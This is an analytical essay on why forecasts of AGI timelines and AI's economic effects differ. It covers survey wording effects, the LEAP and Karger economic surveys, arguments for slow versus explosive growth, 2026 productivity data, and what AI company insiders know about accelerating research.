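A cost limit can also push a forecast back by years. Suppose the first AI with the abilities LEAP requires costs eighty times as much as the people it would replace, and the price halves every year. After four years it would cost five times as much as they do, which is within LEAP's limit. It would become cheaper than them after a little over six years.

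Specialists mix these definitions up too. The AI researchers' 2047 date was for AI doing every task better than people, but RAND's report in one place describes the target as doing "most human professions" as well as a typical person, which is far easier. The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of its own results uses the 90th-percentile professional to define AGI in the main text, but a note refers to beating "the top human performance". Someone who read only the note would think the experts' 2050 date was for something considerably harder.

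### How one person can give several dates

Suppose a forecaster expects an AI company to have a system in 2029 that can do most economically valuable work, at eighty times the human cost. She thinks the price will fall to five times the human cost in 2033, but the system won't be able to do the work of a few office occupations until 2036, and the LEAP panel will agree that it qualifies a year after that. She doesn't expect machines to be better and cheaper than electricians and surgeons until 2048.

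If a journalist asks her when AGI will arrive, she can say 2029. She would answer 2037 in LEAP's survey and 2048 in AI Impacts' survey. If an economist asks when AI will have changed society as much as the industrial revolution did, she might say 2060. In a similar example from RAND's report, a researcher predicts AGI by 2030, an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both turn out to be right.

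In this example, different definitions put the journalist's answer and LEAP's eight years apart, and the gap could be larger if prices fell slowly. But definitions are a poor explanation for most of the real gap. Hassabis's standard is arguably harder to meet than LEAP's, yet he still gives a date of 2028 or 2029. Musk's forecast for the end of 2027 covers all fields. If definitions were the main reason for the disagreement, the leaders with the hardest targets should give dates close to the experts', but they don't.

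The two expert surveys also fit badly with this explanation. High-level machine intelligence should take longer than LEAP's AGI, because its definition includes physical tasks and sets a stricter cost limit. Yet the AI researchers' date of 2047 is slightly earlier than the LEAP experts' 2050. This is weak evidence, since different people answered at different times, but it suggests that many respondents have a general idea of human-level AI in mind and pay little attention to the exact definition.

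### Best guesses, medians and "could"

People who agree on the definition can still report different numbers from the same forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 3% chance of arriving in 2027, 8% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, then 5% in each of the next three years and 2% a year after that. The most likely single year is 2029, but the median is 2036, when the running total reaches 50%.

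Forecasts of new technology are often lopsided. AGI, for example, could be delayed by many decades but can't arrive in the past. A leader who gives a "best guess" may mean the most likely year, which in such a forecast is usually earlier than the median that surveys usually report. This difference doesn't explain Altman's forecast, because if AGI will "probably" arrive by January 2029, the median can't be later than that.

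The word "could" makes even more difference. In 2023, AI researchers gave machines only a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027. Reporting that they thought this could happen would have been accurate, but it would have made them sound a lot like Amodei.

Amodei warned that unemployment *could* reach 10–20%. In a blog post on the LEAP results, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) contrasts the median expert's forecast of 2% growth in white-collar employment with industry leaders who "predict" unemployment of at least 10–20%. This comparison drops the "could" and sets white-collar employment against unemployment across the whole economy. An expert whose median forecast was 2% growth might also give a one-in-ten chance of 10% unemployment, and so fully agree with Amodei's warning.

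### Wording effects in the AI Impacts surveys

Grace and colleagues measured some wording effects directly by randomly assigning researchers different versions of a question. A large difference between the answers to those versions therefore almost certainly comes from the wording.

In the 2023 survey, half the respondents saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and wrote down how many years it would take for a milestone to become that likely. The other half saw three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and wrote down how likely the milestone was within each. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's answers put a 50% chance at 2040 and the second group's at 2057, though both groups came from the same population of researchers. One possible reason is that seeing "50 years" on the form makes 50 years seem like a sensible period to think about.

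The effect went in the same direction in 2016 and 2022. The combined forecast moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The effect is larger than that, but it can't explain the move, because both surveys combined the two versions. Even the later of the two 2023 dates was earlier than the combined 2022 date.

LEAP asked its panellists to supply a year for AGI, which resembles the version of the question that produces earlier dates. If it had listed years and asked for probabilities, the experts' median might well have been later than 2050, even further from the company leaders' forecasts.

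The researchers' dates for "all tasks" and "all occupations" are even further apart, at 69 years, and the gap also exceeded 60 years in the two earlier surveys. Both definitions require unaided machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people, and both exclude advantages that come from simply being human, such as being allowed to sit on a jury.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes this gap, but they point out that the two groups were given different instructions and questions beforehand. Only the group asked about tasks was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who had just said that machines won't be able to replace judges until 2100 would contradict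 themselves by giving 2047 as the date for all occupations.

Another part of the survey gives some reason to prefer the earlier date. Researchers estimated what share of the progress needed for human-level performance their own area had made since they started working in it. At that pace, the median is 19 more years, much closer to the 24 years for all tasks than to the 93 years for all occupations. However, machines won't be able to do everything until the slowest area reaches human level, which may take much longer than the median.

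The December 2024 survey probably has the same problems, since the questions have stayed almost identical from one survey to the next, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The *FAQ* also gives an example where wording hardly mattered. In 2023, researchers answered four different questions about the chance that AI leads to something like human extinction, and the median was 5% on three and 10% on the other.

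In another 2023 survey, by the Forecasting Research Institute, people's answers depended heavily on the answer format. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) reports that the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. A LEAP author replied that this is a particular problem with very small probabilities. That is reasonable, and forecasts of when AGI will arrive are probably less sensitive to the format.

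### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

Bouchard mainly criticized LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The question asked experts to forecast how the panel would vote, and on average they expected rapid progress by 2030 to get 23% of the vote. But when the Forecasting Research Institute launched the panel in November 2025, its post *Introducing LEAP* presented this figure as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Bouchard compares this to confusing a candidate's share of the vote with his chance of winning. If Joe Biden is forecast to get 55% of the votes, his chance of winning might be 70% or 90%.

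titotal separates three questions that are easy to confuse:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening. Suppose also that "rapid" has a 90% chance of being the panel's most common choice if rapid progress happens, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The forecaster's answer to the question about the most common choice is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

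To answer the question about shares, the forecaster has to imagine the votes. Suppose that 49 of 57 panellists will say "rapid" in a fast world, and 13 will say it in a slow one. The best single answer depends on how the organisers score it. If the penalty is the square of the error, the best answer is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 ≈ 21.3 panellists, or 37% of the panel

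If the penalty is simply the size of the error, the best answer is 13 panellists, or 23% of the panel. Moving from 13 to 14 would reduce the error by one in the fast world but increase it by one in the slow world, which is more than three times as likely. (titotal's post gives 35% and 20%, but the numbers work out at 37% and 23%.) This 23% happens to equal the forecaster's probability of rapid progress, but the best answer would be 9% if only 5 panellists said "rapid" in the slow world.

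LEAP scores forecasts by squared error, so this forecaster should have answered 37%. A forecaster who made the same assumptions about the votes and did the arithmetic correctly would answer 23% only if they gave rapid progress less than a 1% chance. A forecaster who expected the panel to be unanimous and correct would answer 23% if they gave rapid progress a 23% chance.

Few panellists probably did any of this. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster has said that he misread it. Some answers are probably estimates of how likely rapid progress is and others are forecasts of a vote, and nobody can now tell which are which.

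By 2 December 2025, the institute had corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Wladawsky-Berger still repeated the "23% chance" from the old version in his post that month.

The institute asked this odd question partly because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, whereas the organisers can count votes and reward the participants who predicted them well. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, also argued that asking a stubborn person to forecast what other experts will say can be useful, because it keeps the person's own opinion out of the answer. He added that the problem did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, since each rests on several pieces of evidence.

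titotal accepts that the other findings stand, but would have asked the experts directly for their own probabilities as well, even though nobody could score the answers. This seems right­, because most people who look up an expert survey want to know what the experts think.

Bouchard originally complained that the "slow" scenario already included a lot of progress. In that scenario, by the end of 2030, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It can resolve most customer complaints and make a three-minute song that listeners judge equal to one from a major record label. Robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. The survey had no lower option, and calling this much progress "slow" may have encouraged people to treat it as the minimum to expect.

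A LEAP author replied that respondents only had to choose the *best* match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. But Bouchard put the chance of such abilities arriving by the end of 2030 well below 1 in 1,000.

Bouchard's estimate for software looks badly wrong. According to RAND's report, METR estimated that a model it tested in December 2025 could complete tasks nearly five hours long 50% of the time. By May 2026 a newer model was completing three-hour tasks 80% of the time. METR's tasks aren't freelance jobs, but doing half of the eight-hour jobs by 2030 no longer seems ambitious. Household robots are a better example for Bouchard, who notes that forecasters on the website Metaculus didn't expect a reliable general-purpose one until mid-2032. The lack of a lower option is still a flaw, because it groups people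 who expected AI to stall with people who expected steady progress.

In its 2026 surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to assume a scenario and then forecast its consequences, which avoids the confusion about votes. But AI keeps advancing even in the "slow" scenario, so the difference between the slow and rapid forecasts probably understates AI's overall effect.

### Which gaps remain

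LEAP gives experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions, so different wording can't explain why the public expects AI to manage eight-hour software tasks much later than the other two groups do. It also can't explain the smaller differences between experts and superforecasters.

Sacher and colleagues ran the best test of company insiders, asking Anthropic's staff and US adults mostly the same questions. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of their report, reports that 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults took part in August 2026.

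| Answer | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of own working time that AI could handle by 2030 (adults with jobs) | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of own current work by 2030 (adults with jobs) | 5% | Over half |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI (adults who use AI at work) | 26% | 59% |

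Both groups were asked about "your own work", but that means nursing or driving to some of the adults and programming to many of the staff, so the groups could give different answers even if they agreed completely about AI. The question about a Nobel-level discovery doesn't depend on the respondent's job, and the groups are 52 percentage points apart on it.

They don't seem to interpret the words differently either. According to the Korean summary, the two groups have similar views of what AI can do now. Sacher and colleagues also find that people who expect AI to do more of their own work expect higher unemployment, and that this link is about equally strong in both groups. When the researchers put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median growth rate for 2030 was 5.4% for the adults and 17.1% for the staff. Different beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed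 most to that gap.

Nobody has published the company leaders' answers to LEAP's questions, so we can't test the gap between them and the experts in the same way, but interviews by Field and colleagues provide some evidence. The 25 researchers they interviewed largely agreed that AI would go from assisting programmers to developing AI by itself, and disagreed only about what would happen next. They seem to have been disagreeing about the same future event. In its report, RAND likewise concludes that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they use the same definition.

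Wording may explain much of the apparent conflict between Amodei and the experts over jobs, because he said only what could happen. It explains less of the gap over AGI. As a rough guess, removing LEAP's requirements about sale, cost and the panel's vote might make the experts' median date five to ten years earlier. That would still be in the 2040s, more than a decade after the latest date any of the four leaders now gives.

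## Does fast technical progress bring fast social and economic change?

Even if everyone agreed that AI would outdo people at most work by 2030, they would still disagree about how much it would speed up economic growth. The median economist thinks US growth would then be about one percentage point a year higher than otherwise, while some researchers think the growth rate could rise roughly tenfold. This is the main disagreement about the size of AI's effects.

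### What each group expects from rapid progress

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public to forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took people eight hours on average.

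Participants first gave forecasts that took everything into account, then new ones assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI finishes years of research in months or days and outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today, so high cost was not a valid reason to forecast slow adoption.

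On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. Yet their median forecast for growth was 2.5% a year in both 2030 and 2050, hardly more than the recent 2.4%. They might seem to have forgotten about AI when they got to the economy, but their answers fit together. For 2030 they expected growth of 2.0% after slow progress, 2.6% after moderate progress and 3.3% after rapid progress. Weighted by the chances they gave each scenario, this comes to

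0.39 × 2.0 + 0.47 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5%

An economist with these views who became certain of rapid progress would raise their growth forecast by only 0.8 percentage points, so doubts about AI's abilities can't be the main reason economists forecast such ordinary growth. Their 2.5% forecast is also fairly optimistic for the profession, since eight of nine official and private forecasts for the same period are around 2%.

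The other groups' median forecasts are higher, but not by much. "AI experts" here means the industry and policy people together.

| Group | Growth in 2050, all things considered | Growth in 2030 after rapid progress | Growth in 2050 after rapid progress | Adults in the labour force in 2050 after rapid progress | Wealth held by the richest 10% in 2050 after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
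| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 55.0% | 80% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 54.0% | 80% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 54.6% | 75% |
| Public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 57.7% | 80% |

The US economy grew by about 4% a year between 1951 and 1973, so most of these figures have a precedent. Even so, the economy would be 25% larger by 2050 under the economists' forecast for rapid progress than under their ordinary forecast.

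About 62% of American adults are in the labour force today, meaning that they have a job or are looking for one. Economists expect this share to fall to about 59% by 2050 even if AI progress is slow, partly because the population is ageing, and to 55% if progress is fast. Karger and colleagues attribute the difference to AI and estimate that it amounts to about 10 million people. Economists expect unemployment of only 6% in the fast scenario, because people who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed. The AI experts expect 8%, which is still below the 10–20% that Amodei has warned about.

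The AI experts also forecast the highest growth, but they are fairly gloomy about ordinary households. After rapid progress, they expect the median household to earn $95,000 in 2050, while the economists expect $100,000. The 2023 figure was about $81,000, and all these figures are adjusted for inflation. The AI experts expect workers' share of the country's output to fall from 55% to 40%, with the rest going to the owners of companies, land and machines. On this view, the economy could grow at more than twice its recent pace while the median household's income rises by only about 17% in 27 years.

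Economists are much less sure about a world with very capable AI than about the ordinary future, and medians don't show this uncertainty. The median economist gave an 80% chance that growth in 2050 would be between 1% and 7% after rapid AI progress. Karger and colleagues pooled all the economists' forecasts for that scenario and found about a one in seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the labour force, which would be a far bigger change than any in the table.

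The study may understate what some people in the industry believe. The final sample includes only 27 industry staff, although the researchers sent about 2,200 invitations. Participants also saw charts of past growth while they answered, which may have kept their forecasts close to the historical range.

### What the groups want governments to do

Karger and colleagues also asked whether the United States should adopt several policies.

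| Share in favour | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for workers displaced by automation | 71.8% | 69.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| More generous unemployment insurance for them | 62.3% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| A universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 37.4% | 34.6% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| A tax on heavy use of electricity for AI | 30.5% | 42.3% | 44.7% | 55.2% |
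| A government job for any adult who wants one | 13.7% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 57.1% |

The public is four times as likely as economists to support a job guarantee. The two groups expect similar growth and employment, so different forecasts can't explain much of this gap. Economists expected a job guarantee to bring more people into the labour force than any other policy they considered, so they must object to it for other reasons, such as its cost or the kind of work it would create. They expected a basic income to reduce the share of adults in the labour force by two percentage points. They favoured retraining most, but some doubted that it could keep up if AI learned new jobs faster than people did.

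### How much of the disagreement is about AI itself

One explanation for the dispute is that people mostly agree about economics and disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variation in the forecasts. The method extends the one that Murphy and colleagues used to separate experts' own uncertainty from their disagreements, by also separating rapid AI progress from everything else:

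V(*Y*) = E[V(*Y* | *R*, *I*)] + E[V(E[*Y* | *R*, *I*] | *R*)] + E[V(E[*Y* | *R*] | *I*)] + V(E[E[*Y* | *R*] | *I*])

*Y* is economic growth, *R* is whether AI progress is rapid, and *I* is a forecaster picked at random. E means an average, V means a variance, and the vertical bar means "given". An example from the study with two forecasters makes the four terms easier to follow.

Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance, and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance, and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Both are also uncertain about growth within each scenario, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points if progress is rapid and 0.6 if it isn't.

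To find the part that comes from disagreement about AI, the method first pools the two growth forecasts for each scenario. A counts for more in the rapid scenario, because A thinks it more likely. The pooled forecasts are 7.6% with rapid progress and 2.24% without it, a gap of 5.36 points. The two forecasters' chances of rapid progress, 40% and 10%, each lie 15 points from their average, which is a variance of 0.15² = 0.0225. The contribution to the variance of growth is therefore

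0.0225 × 5.36² ≈ 0.65

The total variance is about 6.05, so disagreement about AI accounts for 11% of it. Disagreement about growth within each scenario comes to 0.19, or 3%. A and B disagree mainly about AI. The economists in the survey were quite different:

| Source of variation, in the order of the formula | Example | Economists' forecasts of growth in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 8% | 78.7% |
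| Disagreement about growth in a given scenario | 3% | 16.1% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about whether progress will be rapid | 78% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is | 11% | 0.3% |

Most of the variation is ordinary uncertainty about growth rather than disagreement. Nearly all of the disagreement is about what AI would do to the economy. For the other outcomes, too, nearly all of the disagreement is about AI's effects. For the labour force in 2050, disagreement about effects makes up 40% of the variation among economists and 62% among AI experts, while disagreement about how likely rapid progress is makes up less than 1% in both groups.

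This is good evidence that economists would still disagree with each other even if they agreed about AI. But the 0.3% is small largely because economists share the belief that very capable AI would change growth only modestly. The method multiplies disagreement about AI by the *square* of the difference that people expect AI to make, and economists expect rapid progress to add only about one point to growth. If the gap in the example were one point instead of 5.36, the contribution would drop from 0.65 to 0.02, even though A and B would disagree about AI as much as before. In a group that included people who expect 30% growth from AGI, disagreement about when it arrives would matter far more, though the group would also disagree more about its effects.

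There are smaller problems too. Karger and colleagues capped growth forecasts at 10% so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate, but those answers are a large part of the public dispute. They also merged the slow and moderate scenarios, so economists who disagree about which of the two is more likely can appear to disagree about the economy. This probably makes little difference, since the growth forecasts for those scenarios are only 0.6 percentage points apart. Finally, two people who both assume "rapid" progress may imagine different advances in robotics. The researchers found from written explanations that most people who departed from the scenario description assumed faster progress in mental work than in robotics.

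### If AI speeds up AI research

A small 2025 pilot study produced a similar result with different questions. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 people experienced in AI research or AI forecasting, and 10 superforecasters, whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029.

They measured progress by effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one and its algorithms are twice as efficient, effective compute has risen fourfold. Progress counts as three times as fast if effective compute grows as much in a two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

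The experts' median estimate of the chance of this was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. When participants were asked to assume that AI could already outperform human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' estimate rose to 18%, but the experts' rose only to 20.5%. This may be because many of the experts already expected AI to reach that point. Assuming that AI could succeed at day-long research tasks made little difference to either group's estimate, because many participants already expected that by 2027.

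The two groups nearly agreed about the speed of AI progress once they shared an assumption about AI's abilities, but they still disagreed widely about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For each event, the experts' median forecast was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. When participants assumed that AI progress would become three or ten times as fast, both groups raised their forecasts, but the gap remained.

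By Bayes' rule, moving from 0.5% to 18% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 44. The superforecasters evidently didn't think faster AI research was nearly such strong evidence about energy use or disasters. They pointed to technical and physical barriers, and expected people to intervene.

Some of this may still be a disagreement about AI. The experts generally took a threefold speed-up to mean that AGI would exist, while the superforecasters were split on that. The sample was also unrepresentative, with only one computer science doctorate among the experts. It was tiny, and answers to several questions differed by factors of thousands or more, so one or two extra people could have shifted the medians a lot. The exact percentages are unreliable, but a gap as wide as 18% against 0.5% is hard to explain by sampling alone.

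### Why capable AI might change the economy slowly

The best-known argument for slow change comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology". They mean that AI will spread through society as earlier technologies did, and at a similar pace. They don't mean that it is unimportant, since electricity was also a normal technology in this sense.

They divide the process into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates this with lawyers. Training a better language model is invention, turning it into a useful tool for legal research is innovation, and the adoption of that tool by large numbers of law firms is diffusion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on his work with Kapoor, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, in which people change what they do because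 the technology exists.

Rapid AI progress speeds up the first stage and perhaps the second. A law firm still has to find out when an AI tool makes mistakes, decide who is liable for them, and work out what to charge if it bills by the hour and the work now takes minutes. Hospitals and airlines also need permission from regulators, who will want to see how the system performs over months of real use. Narayanan also stresses the big gap between models and products, and that tests of models don't measure how useful the products are.

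Economists in Karger and colleagues' survey made much the same argument. Their most common reason for expecting modest growth was uneven and delayed adoption, and they often compared AI to electricity, cars and personal computers. Electric motors did little for factories at first, because owners used them to turn the same long shafts that steam engines had turned. The large gains came decades later, when firms rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Other economists mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, and the years it takes to build power plants.

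Even full adoption might not bring fast economic change if AI can't do everything. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the divide largely to "weak links", the slow steps that some LEAP experts also expect to hold back the rest of the economy. Its main example is a paper by growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100.

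The formula for automated research roughly shows why weak links matter so much. If AI does a fifth of all work for free, and the people who used to do it move to the remaining work, output can rise by at most 25%. Spread over twenty years, that adds about 1.1 percentage points a year to growth. Automating nine-tenths of work makes output ten times as high, which adds about 12 points a year over the same period.

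The economists' forecasts for 2050 therefore look like forecasts for a world in which AI has taken over roughly a fifth of the work. That is surprisingly little twenty years after robots became able to help in any factory. The economists would answer that the scenario describes what AI *can* do, and that people may not let it or may not get round to it. Superforecasters seem to think so too. They expect generative AI to assist with only 33% of work hours in 2050 after rapid progress, compared with the economists' 62%. (A low figure could also mean that AI does whole jobs by itself, so that there are fewer human hours left to assist.)

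Spending patterns could strengthen the effect. When machines made food and clothes cheap, people spent a larger share of their income on things that machines couldn't make cheap, such as education and care. If AI makes software and legal advice almost free, people may spend much of the savings on care from other people, where productivity grows slowly. Economists forecast that if AI progresses rapidly, care and service jobs will rise from 46% of the labour force to 57% by 2050.

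Narayanan and Kapoor's view also gives a reason to doubt all forecasts of AI's social effects, including the forecast that they will come slowly. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that a technology's social effects come from complicated interactions with people, so nobody can predict them from the technology alone. Most observers didn't foresee AI companions or "AI psychosis", while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections has not materialised.

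### Why growth might explode

The opposite argument is that rich economies grow slowly now because their number of workers grows slowly. A company that buys a second excavator gains little unless it also hires a second driver, and the number of drivers grows only as fast as the population. Machines that needed no driver would remove this limit.

Suppose a robot that does everything a worker does costs $100,000 to build and produces $50,000 worth of goods a year after its running costs. If its owners spend half of that on more robots, the number of robots and their output both grow by 25% a year, without any new workers having to be born or trained. The growth rate depends on how cheap robots are and how much the owners reinvest, and growth can continue at that rate until something else runs short, such as energy, metals or land.

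Automated research would make this faster still. AI that improves the design of robots and chips makes the next generation cheaper, which leaves more money for research, and the cycle repeats. Economists normally expect new ideas to get harder to find, so research needs ever more people to keep up its pace. But if researchers are software, a richer economy can run more of them, and growth itself could accelerate. Karger and colleagues cite a review in which Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if companies develop AI that can broadly replace human labour.

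"Explosive" growth usually means at least 30% a year. At that rate the economy doubles in less than three years, compared with twenty years at the economists' 3.5%. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast such growth with the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add a total of less than 2% to US output over ten years. They helped build a model called GATE to bridge the two positions, and found that it produced surges in growth more easily than they had expected. They recommend "moderate optimism". A model like this can show what follows from a set of assumptions, but it can't show that AI will be able to replace most workers.

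Many economists don't believe such numbers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of Karger and colleagues' survey, several pointed out that no developed country has ever sustained double-digit growth. This is a sensible base rate, but it comes mostly from economies where labour was scarce because workers couldn't be manufactured. It is therefore weaker evidence about a world without that constraint.

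Physical limits are a better objection. Power plants, mines and chip factories take years to build, and each needs the products of the others. Robots might build them faster, but concrete would still need time to set, and local residents could still object to a mine. An economy growing at 30% would have to overcome all these obstacles at once, and a single severe bottleneck could keep growth much lower. Comparisons with software are misleading because a program can be copied in a second.

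Survey respondents who forecast high growth thought that scientific breakthroughs would outweigh the obstacles. Some doubted that the question would make sense by then. They asked, for example, whether output from outer space would count towards US GDP.

The two sides disagree most about how much work would remain that only people can do or are allowed to do. If a large share remains, the economists' forecasts are reasonable however clever the AI is. If that share shrinks towards nothing, the excavator argument applies and growth of 3.5% looks far too low. The 14% chance that economists give to rapid progress is irrelevant to this disagreement.

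### Growth, productivity and jobs in 2026

US productivity is growing somewhat faster than it did in the 2010s. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour outside farming was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year in the twelve years before that. But the average since 1947 is 2.2%, so growth has only returned to about its long-run rate.

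The economists in Karger and colleagues' study expected productivity growth of 2.0% by 2030 if AI progress was slow, 2.5% if it was moderate and 3.2% if it was rapid. The latest annual figure is close to their forecast for moderate progress. The bureau's figures don't separate AI from other causes, and the period includes the pandemic, so it would be a mistake to credit AI with all of this growth.

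Productivity growth in the third quarter alone was much stronger, at an annual rate of 4.9%, the highest since 2020. But a single quarter is weak evidence, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics had first estimated that quarter's growth at 3.6%, and the annual figure at 2.1%, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

Revisions of this size can easily hide the effect of AI. The economists expected the share of work hours that AI assists to rise from about 3% in 2024 to 10% in 2030. If AI saves a quarter of the time in those hours, that increase adds roughly 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, the same as the revision to the annual figure. AI use could therefore be growing just as the economists expected without a visible effect in the national statistics yet.

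The labour figures are also ambiguous. Businesses produced 2.6% more than a year earlier with only 0.2% more hours of work. We would expect this if AI were replacing some labour, but an ageing workforce or lower immigration could produce the same pattern. Workers received 52.7% of output, the lowest share since records began in 1947. Economists forecast a falling share whether or not AI progress is rapid, so the low share is not evidence for either scenario.

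Studies of particular jobs find more change. Karger and colleagues describe one by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it wasn't strongly linked to whether the young people's employers had adopted AI. Something else, such as weaker demand for the work that young graduates do, might explain at least part of the fall.

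Revenue at AI companies is a useful sign of how fast businesses are buying AI, but it is a cost to the buyers. That spending leads to economic growth only if the buyers produce more as a result, or produce the same amount with less and put the freed workers and money to use elsewhere.

All of this indicates that explosive growth has not begun. But the argument for explosive growth is about AI that can replace most workers and researchers, which businesses don't have yet, so ordinary growth in 2026 is only weak evidence against it. It is stronger evidence against the prediction that today's chatbots and coding tools would transform the whole economy by now.

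## Do insiders know something that others do not?

AI company leaders know things about AI that people outside their firms don't. In November 2026, several well-informed outsiders brought their forecasts forward because of a partial account of Anthropic's internal data. But much of what the leaders know becomes public within months. Even before the most striking internal evidence existed, they were predicting that human-level AI would arrive before 2030. So private information probably explains only a small part of the roughly twenty-year gap between their forecasts and the median expert's.

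### What insiders see, and how long it stays private

Insiders' most obvious advantage is access to unreleased models. Some of these are never sold, and staff may use one to build its successor while the public still has the previous generation. Leaders also know what their researchers plan to try next, how much computing power they will have for it and how well they expect it to work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model during its investigation, so the company's leaders can presumably see them too.

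Insiders also use AI on a scale that few other people can afford. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices developers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Someone with a $20 monthly subscription might have the same model but never find out what it can do with that much computing time.

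Two releases in September 2026 give a minimum for how far ahead insiders are. METR (2026) had ten working days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic, so a working version existed at least two weeks before release. OpenAI was training GPT-6 Astra by 20 July and released it in September, at least six weeks later. The real leads must be longer, because a company has to build a model before anyone can test it. A lead of two to six months seems a reasonable guess for a typical model, and research plans may stay private for a year or more.

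Data on how fast the research is going can also stay private for months. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company sounded less sure in a private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public learned this about three months later, along with METR's opinion that Anthropic's models from July had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

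If progress is twice as fast as it used to be, a three-month lead equals six months of progress at the old pace. A full year's lead would equal only two years, a tenth of the gap between the leaders and the median expert. But this calculation could understate the value of private information. Someone who learns that progress is *accelerating* may reasonably expect a distant milestone many years sooner, even if everyone else finds out three months later. The data on research speed therefore matter more than an early look at any one model.

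### What the companies' data show

From August to October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They also held about fifteen interviews but didn't test the unreleased models themselves. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

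The main publishable evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

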